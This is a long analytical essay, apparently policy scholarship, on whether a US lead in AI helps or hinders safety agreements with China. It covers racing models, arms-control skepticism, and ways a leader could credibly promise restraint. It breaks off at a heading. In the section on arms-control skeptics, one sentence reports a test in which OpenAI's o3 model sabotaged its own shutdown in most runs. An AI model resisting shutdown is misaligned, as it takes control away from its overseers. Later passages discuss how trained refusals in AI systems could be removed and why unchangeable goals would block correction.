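The nuclear nonproliferation system is the best historical example for this side of the debate. Most of the world's governments renounced nuclear weapons and let inspectors check their compliance, while a few stronger states kept their weapons.

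By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to countries without them. Governments that would have to renounce the bomb objected to a permanent division between countries with it and countries without it, and won concessions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the nuclear powers to pursue negotiations on disarmament. It requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, but doesn't require this of the five nuclear powers it recognizes. Negotiators in the 1960s expected many more countries to build the bomb. More than thirty have explored building it, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

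Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain this result as collusion between two superpowers. Washington and Moscow had learned early that the spread of nuclear weapons disrupted their own alliances. The two governments then acted as a cartel and coerced some of the states that held out. This was feasible only because most states complied voluntarily under a grand bargain, which left few to coerce. Coe and Vaynman support their account with the history of the negotiations and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted.

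If they are right, the NPT is good evidence that strong states can impose safety rules on weaker ones, but not that one state can impose them on its main rival, since neither superpower asked the other to give up its bomb. The superpowers look more like Snidal's small group than Kindleberger's single benefactor. China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep a monopoly, and did not join until 1992. The equivalent for AI would be Washington and Beijing jointly restraining everyone else, and they would have to be cooperating already to set that up.

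*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) offers another explanation for the voluntary part of the bargain. The gap between the nuclear powers and everyone else was wide and publicly known, so starting a race would have been futile for most countries, and help with civilian technology was worth having. Even Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build a bomb, decided not to take the risk. North Korea, which was much weaker but far more hostile, built one. A commanding lead in AI might similarly discourage a rival that minded being behind as little as Brazil did.

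### Gaining the lead first and offering a deal later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea of bargaining from strength to AI in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the United States and its allies to race to superintelligence and, once they were clearly going to win, to offer China a settlement. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that nobody would interfere in its affairs. In return, it would accept safety norms and a ban on the spread of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to agree because by then it would have no better choice. He also thought the offer could prevent a desperate last attempt at sabotage.

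Dario Amodei's version that year, in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, relied on a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and build AI faster. Amodei hoped the coalition would gain military superiority, which it would use as pressure while offering a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported it. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining opponents would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting the offer.

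Either plan can work only if the rival is far enough behind to accept second place and the leader still wants a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain of this kind, in which the state that is behind stops pursuing one technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the rewards for being first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A rival close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead gains little from the rival's restraint and so has little reason to give anything up.

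Whether the leader offers money or technology also matters. If the leader pays the rival to stop racing, the rival falls further behind each year, its threat to start again becomes less credible, and the leader loses its reason to keep paying. A rival that foresees this may refuse the money. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks its word, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager find that such a bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

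These results favor making a deal while the rival could still catch up, rather than waiting until victory is certain. By then the leader needs the deal least, and the rival has the most reason to doubt that the leader will honor it (the commitment problem). The deal most likely to last also leaves the rival able to compete again, which a leader seeking permanent supremacy wants to prevent.

Amodei has continued to argue for a lead. A few months after the 2024 essay, in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he compared very powerful AI to one country suddenly gaining ten million Nobel-level scientists. In January 2026, when the US government was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he likened the sale to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

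His company, Anthropic, made the argument at length in a May 2026 policy paper that describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, as summarized in Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*, the United States keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months, which lets it set the norms for transparency and safety. In the second, China catches up or overtakes the United States, and authoritarian governments shape the rules.

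The paper treats computing power as the basis of the lead. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Yet Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic blames partly on smuggled chips and on access to American computing power through foreign data centers. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the gap between the best Chinese and American models was "several months or more". If he is right, the United States is much further ahead in chips than in models, and may not yet have the kind of lead these plans would have it use in bargaining.

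Amodei's emphasis has since shifted toward allies. In a 2026 policy essay, he warned that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. Scholars at Fudan University describe the essay's international proposal as a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies that would coordinate the governance of AI risks, share critical supplies and tighten controls on chips. A hostile commentator in The Daily Wire nonetheless saw a deal with China in Anthropic's plans. The commentator argued that the company wants strong safety rules at home first and negotiations with China on that basis, and is using the rivalry to protect its market position.

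American leadership may well be enough to set norms for allies and customers. China has less reason to follow norms it did not help write, unless its companies want to sell in those markets or its government gets something in return. The 2024 essays at least addressed that problem by including an offer to adversaries.

### A lead as room for caution

Aschenbrenner also argued that if the United States were a year or two ahead instead of a month or two, its developers could spend part of that time making superintelligence safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already worked out, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), how cautious a lead allows a developer to be.

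In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e, which they call enmity, measures how bad it is to lose. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as the disaster if e is 1.

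Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions s, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own precautions to just below s − Δ. It would then win and have a chance of about s − Δ of building a safe AI. If it accepts second place, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e

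The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. This matches the result in the paper, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also derive as a special case of a more general model. They also find that the rival takes 1 − e times the leader's precautions.

| Lead (Δ) | How bad it is to lose (e) | Leader's precautions | Rival's precautions | Chance of disaster |
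|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 50% |

A larger lead makes the leader safer if nothing else changes. If e also rises, the leader becomes safer only if its lead grows by a larger factor than e does. For example, if a state increases its lead by half, from 0.30 to 0.45, but in doing so convinces its rival that losing would mean lasting subordination, e might rise from 0.4 to 0.9. The chance of disaster would then double from 25 to 50 percent, and the state would need a lead of 0.675 to bring it back to 25 percent.

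Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same e, but the derivation uses only the rival's. The rival's temptation to overtake limits the leader's caution. A government that was quite relaxed about losing could therefore still have to cut corners because its rival was terrified of losing.

Seeking permanent supremacy is likely to raise both Δ and e. Subsidies at home and export controls abroad are meant to increase Δ. If the rival believes the leader intends never to let anyone catch up, e rises too, because the loser would have no second chance. Whether the pursuit makes the world safer or more dangerous is therefore an empirical question of how much it extends the lead and how much worse it makes defeat look to the rival.

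The model also provides a serious argument for supremacy. If the leader's advantage, Δ, is 1 or more, the rival cannot win even by abandoning every precaution, and the leader can be completely careful however much the rival hates losing. A state that already had such a lead would be safe from this kind of race, so the danger lies in trying to gain one. But the model covers only accidents and leaves out what the winner does with its power. It also leaves out sabotage and treaties, because the rival can choose only how many precautions to take.

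### Luck, secrecy and desperate rivals

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using "decisiveness" to measure how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. If the outcome is mostly luck, a state gains little by cutting precautions, so both sides take care. When a tiny advantage decides the race, cutting precautions helps a state win, and the risk of disaster is usually higher. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could itself be dangerous, because governments that believe it will expect cutting precautions to help them win.

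They also trace enmity to two causes. States may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing the race would badly damage a state's security. The United States would probably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals would take few safety risks to build a slightly better fighter jet. A leader that describes AI as the key to unchallengeable power emphasizes the second cause, even if its relations with the rival are otherwise tolerable.

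Rival states compete less when they learn that one is far ahead, but they cut corners on safety when they learn they are nearly level. In a simulation with the parameter e set to 0.9, open information was riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6, on a scale where 0 means the outcome is pure luck. So unless the race is very decisive, a leader that is far ahead has a safety reason to share some evidence of its lead with its rival.

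In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles of its own. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

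The loser's carelessness also matters if both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then bears only part of the harm from its own negligence, and the total risk rises. For AI, it is probably more realistic to assume that both sides run such tests, since laboratories in both countries test and release models continually. In the table, the rival's precautions fall from 0.45 to 0.05 as the leader pulls further ahead and enmity rises. This fall is more worrying if both sides can cause a disaster than if only the winner can.

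A wider gap between the leader and its rival is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states use a risky technology before they have learned to control it. If the rivalry is moderate, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state waits until it has caught up. If the rivalry is intense and the lagging state is fairly capable, it takes the risk of using the technology early, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. The leader's progress may therefore make the rival more reckless when the gap is somewhere between a close race and an unassailable lead.

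Having fewer competitors usually reduces the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams increase the danger in most circumstances, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Dominance can reduce the number of competitors, and so can merging projects, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend because it also reduces enmity.

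A state that is more certain of its lead may also be less interested in an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two governments that choose between pausing completely and racing at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the governments are certain about what it takes to build superintelligence, this can encourage a confident front-runner to race. If they are less certain, under some conditions neither can be sure of winning, and both may accept a moratorium out of self-interest.

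There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe and an unsafe option. The safe option moved them one step forward, while the unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more but added to their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

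In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often and people who were ahead chose it less. The effect of being ahead was fragile. It applied when both players had just played safe, and was statistically significant (p = 0.048) only when the analysis also accounted for each person's first move. The opponent's last move was a more consistent predictor, since participants tended to answer an unsafe choice with another. Participants were individuals who risked a setback only to themselves, so the results are at best suggestive about governments that could harm everyone. Leaders who played safe also gave up extra speed, which only the unsafe option provided, so players could get ahead only by choosing it more often than their opponent.

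## The case that agreements with rivals fail whatever the leader's aims

Skeptics of arms control believe that hostile governments would cheat or refuse inspection whatever the leader's aims. If they are right, the leader loses nothing by announcing that it intends to stay ahead forever.

### Why China might want a treaty

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply this view to AI. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They see two reasons for China to want an AI treaty. The first is that American law would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run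 them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors would have nothing useful to count. Cold War treaties capped missiles and launchers, but the same AI model can draft a contract and then a phishing email without any visible change in equipment. They would rather deny China the inputs to AI, such as chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, while the United States moves as fast as it can. They cite estimates that Western control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

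Their objection to a treaty is hard to reconcile with the policy they prefer. They say that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, yet they want governments to track it closely enough to keep it from China, including chips already sold. They admit that enforcement is imperfect. Singapore has charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities have sought access to such chips through cloud services. A government that closed those gaps would know where most of the world's advanced chips were, and any treaty on computing power would have to start with that information. Evasion would still undermine a treaty more than an embargo, because a partly evaded embargo slows China somewhat, whereas a treaty would hold back only the side that obeyed it.

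### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that the more motivated nations are to fight one another, the less interest they have in significant limits on their weapons. He concluded that arms control agreements are "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase he borrowed from the columnist George Will. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) updates the argument for China and Russia. Trachtenberg writes that the United States doesn't need such agreements with Britain or France, and can't get useful ones from governments that want to overturn the international order the United States is defending.

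In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles, though the US Senate never ratified it. In the same period they made little progress on limiting weapons for attacking satellites. Hostility alone doesn't explain the difference, because the same two rivals were negotiating over both weapons at the same time. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace it to the technology. American intelligence could by then tell a military missile from a space rocket, but a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

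Gray's paradox is testable only if its defenders say beforehand which agreements would be important. Otherwise, they could dismiss any agreement that rivals sign, including SALT II, as unimportant.

The paradox is also weaker evidence than it seems that the leader's aims don't matter. If political hostility prevents agreements, a bid for permanent supremacy could prevent them by making the rival more hostile. Skeptics must therefore also claim that a rival's hostility does not depend on what the leader does. Dodge (2026) comes close to this claim in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, arguing that adversaries arm for their own political purposes, with "minimal regard" for what the United States does or doesn't do. As evidence, Dodge notes that the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and reduced its forces after the Cold War, and China later began a major nuclear build-up.

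That history is a reason not to expect rivals to return restraint, but it doesn't show how they respond to a bid for supremacy. Dodge also argues that adversaries use negotiations to limit the American programs that trouble them most. Governments that do this are paying close attention to what the United States builds.

### Using talks to catch up

Some of the evidence that China uses safety talks to narrow the gap comes from McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council when the two governments met to discuss AI in 2024. He writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts to explain shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

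This is one side's account, and the complaint he describes was an attempt to speed China up rather than slow the United States down. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw a more practical lesson from the 2024 meeting. They want both governments to send senior officials with technical experts, keep export controls off the agenda and exchange good practices without negotiating a treaty.

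Even if China's main motive is to catch up, an agreement could still leave both countries better off. Suppose it reduces the risk of a disaster, which is worth 3 to each country, and shifts the balance of power by 2 in China's favor. China gains 5 and the United States gains 1. If the shift is 4, the United States loses 1 and should refuse. So China's desire for an advantage is not enough reason to reject a deal, and Washington also has to estimate how much the deal would reduce the shared danger. Dodge and Hochberg can hardly put that danger at zero, since they report a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to allow the shutdown.

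Both sides can also seek an advantage from the same treaty. Trachtenberg presents the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses as a Soviet attempt to hold back American technology. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration pursued the treaty for disarmament, stability and an advantage of its own.

Who gains from a limit on AI depends on whether it preserves the American lead or lets China catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal to slow AI that leaves China permanently in second place. A United States committed to permanent supremacy would reject any deal that let China catch up. There might then be no deal that both governments would accept, but the American aim would be as much a cause as China's refusal to stay second.

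### Which limits general-purpose technology defeats

As Dodge and Hochberg argue, AI's many civilian uses make it hard to control, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that every modern arms control agreement has limited something with civilian uses. They studied how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of 24 technologies, and how widely armed forces and the economy use each one. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

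| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements faced few obstacles from the technology | Warships and aircraft: agreements avoided inspections or restricted them |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear technology: agreements relied on intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent space technology: almost no agreements |

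Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in the bottom right cell, so they are about as pessimistic as Dodge and Hochberg about limiting military AI capabilities. But they suggest that governments could limit behavior instead, because others can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the software behind it. However, a violation becomes visible only after it has done harm.

The United States and China agreed in 2024 that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire doubts that this agreement about behavior can serve as a model, because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

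Training a large model is also easier to observe than using one. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the thousands of chips need power, cooling and networks, so a large training cluster resembles a missile silo more closely than a biology laboratory does. The example of a model that switches between tasks is therefore a strong argument against policing how people use AI, but a weaker one against limiting the largest training runs. Daley warns that better algorithms could make such a limit obsolete by letting developers train a dangerous model within it.

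Information sharing faces fewer of these problems, since neither side has to count or cap anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that breakthroughs in AI safety testing could well come from Chinese researchers, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them.

### What past cheating proves

Skeptics can cite many broken treaties. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, distinguishes open withdrawal from hidden cheating. Japan openly left the naval treaties in 1934 and built as it liked. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

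These cases show that signing a treaty does not bind a determined government. To show that the treaties were worthless, skeptics would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the convention did not deprive the United States of an arsenal it wanted to keep. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights, as an agreement that remained useful despite violations. Concerns about Russian compliance dated from at least 2010, yet information from the flights helped Washington respond to Russian activities in Ukraine in 2014. The superpowers also negotiated their 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles while Soviet violations of earlier treaties remained unresolved.

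Dodge and Hochberg are confident that China would cheat on an AI treaty because of its record in trade agreements and the records of Germany and the Soviet Union in arms treaties. The Chinese government requires companies in China to register and test their AI models. This suggests that Beijing could make its companies obey an international rule, but it is weak evidence about whether Beijing would enforce one that mainly helped the United States.

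Cheating matters more if a single violation could decide the contest. A side that hides a few missiles can still be deterred, but one that hides a training run might, on some views of AI, gain a lasting advantage. Daley observes that if a rival detects such a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, it learns what happened but gets no warning. This objection is stronger the more likely AI is to give someone a decisive strategic advantage so suddenly. It is much weaker against a promise to share warnings about dangerous models, because a side that breaks the promise gains little beyond the warnings it receives.

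### Monitoring in place of trust

Trachtenberg's argument depends heavily on China's and Russia's hostile goals. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, reply that with sufficient monitoring there is "no need for trust". If the other side would immediately detect cheating and respond, even a government that wants to overturn the existing order has no reason to cheat. They attribute the rarity of agreements to the transparency–security trade-off, which can block a deal both sides want. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise proposes a safety pact that relies on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes rather than trust between the two governments.

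Skeptics answer that no such monitoring exists for AI. Dodge and Hochberg say that AI makes the necessary visibility impossible, and McGuire thinks nobody could verify an agreement now. This is the skeptics' best argument, and some supporters of arms control accept much of it. Daley writes that whether monitors could check large computing clusters without exposing secrets to a hostile state "remains conjecture", but nobody has shown that such checks are impossible.

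But if monitoring is the obstacle, the leader's aims matter again. A government will resist inspections more strongly if it thinks the other side wants to use the inspectors' findings against it. Coe and Vaynman find that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections of Iraq because he feared they would help the United States overthrow him, even though by then he had no banned weapons program to hide. The leader may also refuse to be monitored. Daley points out that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a state expecting a durable monopoly has little reason to let others monitor its progress. An agreement could then fail even if the rival was willing to keep it.

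### Evidence that would count against the view

An agreement to talk would mean little. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trachtenberg and R Street both favor talking to rivals, and R Street also supports crisis channels and voluntary norms. If a declaration of supremacy made those talks less productive, the United States would lose something that the skeptics themselves value.

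Chinese appeals for cooperation are also a poor test of China's sincerity. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts urge major AI powers to share responsibility instead of treating progress as a contest with one winner. A government would encourage such statements whether it sincerely feared AI or hoped to slow the Americans down.

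The skeptics' case would be much weaker if China, while still hostile to the United States, accepted monitoring of a limit that required it to give up something it valued, and then kept to that limit for years. Skeptics would need to agree beforehand that the limit was important. The claim that China wants limits only to slow the leader would look wrong if China caught up and still asked for them.

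McGuire predicts that China would become more willing to accept limits, and more afraid to break them, if tighter export controls widened the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. If that happened, an agreement's chances would depend on what the leader did, though that would be a reason to pursue a larger lead. Following Dodge and Hochberg's advice would make their view harder to test, because a government that never seeks an agreement cannot find out whether its rival would have kept one.

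## The case that a leader can keep its lead and still reassure rivals

A rival may resent being second, but it has the most reason to fight or refuse agreements if it fears how the leader will use its strength. Some scholars conclude that a leader could stay ahead and still win cooperation by convincingly limiting its own freedom of action.

### A dominant state that binds itself

In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) argues that a state that has just won a major war has three choices: dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they are willing to join. Weaker states will join only if they stop fearing that the victor will dominate or abandon them.

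To calm those fears, the winner puts limits on itself. Between 1944 and 1951, at the height of its power, the United States led the creation of the Bretton Woods financial institutions, the United Nations, NATO and security treaties in Asia. These locked other countries into arrangements that suited Washington, but also restricted how Washington could use its power. Ikenberry compares such an order to a constitution, because its rules "limit the returns to power". Under a constitution, a party that loses an election can accept the result because it has not lost everything and may win next time.

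Applied to AI, this argument favors a large lead but counts against a permanent one. Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make a settlement easier, because the leader is strong enough to give up short-term gains for a lasting order, and weaker states have more to fear if they stay outside it. But weaker states accept their position partly because they expect it to be temporary, and they lose that reason if the leader intends that nobody ever catch up.

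The order of 1945 mostly joined the United States to democratic allies, and Ikenberry thinks democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states. In the one case he offers that involves a rival, he argues that Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. But the Soviet Union was close to collapse at the time, and Russian leaders later complained that the West had taken advantage of them by enlarging NATO.

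Schweller (2001) praised the book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* but doubted its central idea, that interlocking institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. There is more reason for this doubt with AI. Allies can create problems for the United States when it breaks the rules, because it needs their bases, markets and votes. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might need none of these.

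### Promising not to use an advantage

In February 2026 Liam Patell and Oliver Guest took up that extreme case in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. The promise covers only survival, so the leader could still be richer, better armed and more influential than anyone. Patell and Guest recommend making this promise for the leader's own sake, to keep a frightened rival from starting a preventive war.

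The promise would have to cover what American companies build as well as what the government owns. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

Two problems make a leader's promise of restraint hard to believe. First, power will shift. A state's behavior while others can still hurt it is weak evidence of how it will behave when they cannot, and a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Second, intentions may change. Voters can replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, and officials who never wanted to dominate anyone may change their minds once they can.

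A leader can make its word more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds:

- **Tying hands.** The leader pays only if it breaks the promise. A public pledge works this way if breaking it would damage the leader's reputation.
- **Sunk costs.** The leader pays now, whatever it does later, for example by scrapping expensive weapons.
- **Installment costs.** The leader pays in the future, again whatever it does, for example by committing itself to years of spending on research into safer AI.
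- **Reducible costs.** The leader pays now and recovers the payment if it keeps the promise, like a tenant who leaves a deposit.

### Why an aggressive leader would copy the signal

The appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint* model these ideas as a game. The leader knows whether it is aggressive or restrained, and sends a signal. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to trample the rival.

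Suppose both sides value a peaceful future at 0 and would each lose 20 in a preventive war. If the leader tramples the rival, the rival loses 100, while an aggressive leader gains 100 and a restrained leader gains nothing. Without a signal of which type the leader is, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the leader is aggressive, because its expected loss from waiting is then greater than the certain loss of 20 from war.

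A leader might scrap weapons worth 15 to prove its good intentions. A restrained leader would do this because losing 15 is better than losing 20 in a war. An aggressive leader has even more reason to do it, because it can avoid the war, wait for its advantage and then overpower the rival, which leaves it 85 ahead even after losing the weapons. It would give up as much as 120 for that opportunity, while a restrained leader would stop at 20. An aggressive leader will therefore match any sacrifice a restrained leader would make, so the rival learns nothing from it. Installment costs fail as signals for the same reason.

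| Signal | Size | Leader's result if it keeps the promise | Aggressive leader's result if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 15 | −15 | 85 |
| Installment cost | 15 | −15 | 85 |
| Tying hands | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Reducible cost | 110 | 0 | −10 |

Tying hands and reducible costs can reassure a rival by making trampling less attractive than keeping the promise. In both cases, the penalty must at least equal the gain from trampling, which is 100 here. Even an aggressive leader would then hold back, so the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces.

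The table gives tying hands a penalty of only 30 because reputational damage probably could not impose a much larger one. One survey experiment found that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances credible. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them. A deposit has an advantage here because the leader can choose its size.

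A restrained leader may also turn aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival then holds back only while the chance of this is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from trampling, or 20 percent in the example. Suppose each presidential term brings a 10 percent chance of such a change. The risk is then 19 percent after two terms and 27 percent after three, which is more than the rival can tolerate. This calculation assumes that the newly aggressive leader would break the promise. A deposit large enough to stop an aggressive leader would stop this one too, unless it valued domination more than the rival had allowed for.

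### Laws, deposits and automatic penalties

Some obstacles to an attack need no new technology. Patell and Guest suggest that developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their AI models should behave. The Defense Department could stop using a rule that lets it tell only a handful of people in Congress about certain secret programs, at least for weapons that AI helped to design. Congress could also demand a say before any attack on another state. Such a law would need careful wording, because an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and last only an afternoon, while a bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

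Patell and Guest do not think any one of these steps would be enough, though several together might be. They also warn that new rules for AI weapons could alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons are on the way.

The United States could send a stronger signal by placing something valuable in escrow with a third party and forfeiting it if it attacked. Money is a poor choice because the United States would eventually want it back and could wait until then to attack. Patell and Guest think AI chips are more promising. The United States could install many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for ordinary work. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

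A leader strong enough to overpower a rival might also be able to take back its deposited chips by force. It would have to do both at once, though, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival.

The arrangement is risky for the leader. In the model, the leader also forfeits the deposit if the rival attacks anyway, so a deposit of 110 would turn a loss of 20 into a loss of 130. Chips held abroad could also be easier for the rival to steal or sabotage. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such an arrangement today, and they propose it for a future in which war looks much closer.

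An automatic penalty would not need a host country. For example, sensors that detected an American first strike could cut the power to important military data centers. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a roughly similar rule: United Nations sanctions would return after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival that could fake evidence of a first strike could use the mechanism to disable American forces, and a larger penalty would make faking the evidence more tempting.

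### Removing the ability to attack

The leader could also try to make an attack impossible, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls a foreclosure guarantee. A rival that believed the guarantee would not have to worry about the leader's intentions or next election. One version would build AI systems without certain abilities, such as designing new superweapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Another would leave those abilities in place but make the systems refuse to use them against other countries, even on the operator's orders.

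Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a rival would struggle to check either guarantee. It would need to confirm that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no others existed. Inspecting the known systems could reveal how to build them, and their owner could cheaply remove a trained refusal after the inspectors left. To rule out hidden systems, the rival might have to track most of the large-scale computing power in the United States.

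Even a perfectly verified system could contribute to an attack indirectly. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make a scientific discovery that human engineers could use to build them. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would rule out much of the research that makes AI valuable.

The guarantee would also have to cover later systems, because AI already helps to build its own successors, and a harmless model offers little reassurance if it can help to create a dangerous one. Each generation would therefore have to refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. Nobody knows how to ensure this. The guarantee also depends on making some of a system's goals impossible to change, which would prevent engineers from correcting any faults they found in those goals. Reassuring the rival this way could therefore increase the risk of the accidents that safety cooperation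 is supposed to prevent.

Similar guarantees might apply to weapons. Engineers could design "active shields", which fire only after detecting an attack. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large enough part of the leader's arsenal and the leader could not secretly remove the restriction. Each side would also want to deceive the sensors, the leader by faking an attack to unlock its weapons and the rival by hiding a real one to keep them locked. A missile that switched itself off on entering the rival's airspace would only need to detect its own location, which is simpler than detecting an attack. But it could not be used to retaliate against that rival, so no government would accept this limit on the weapons it relied on for deterrence.

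### Why doubt makes reassurance easier

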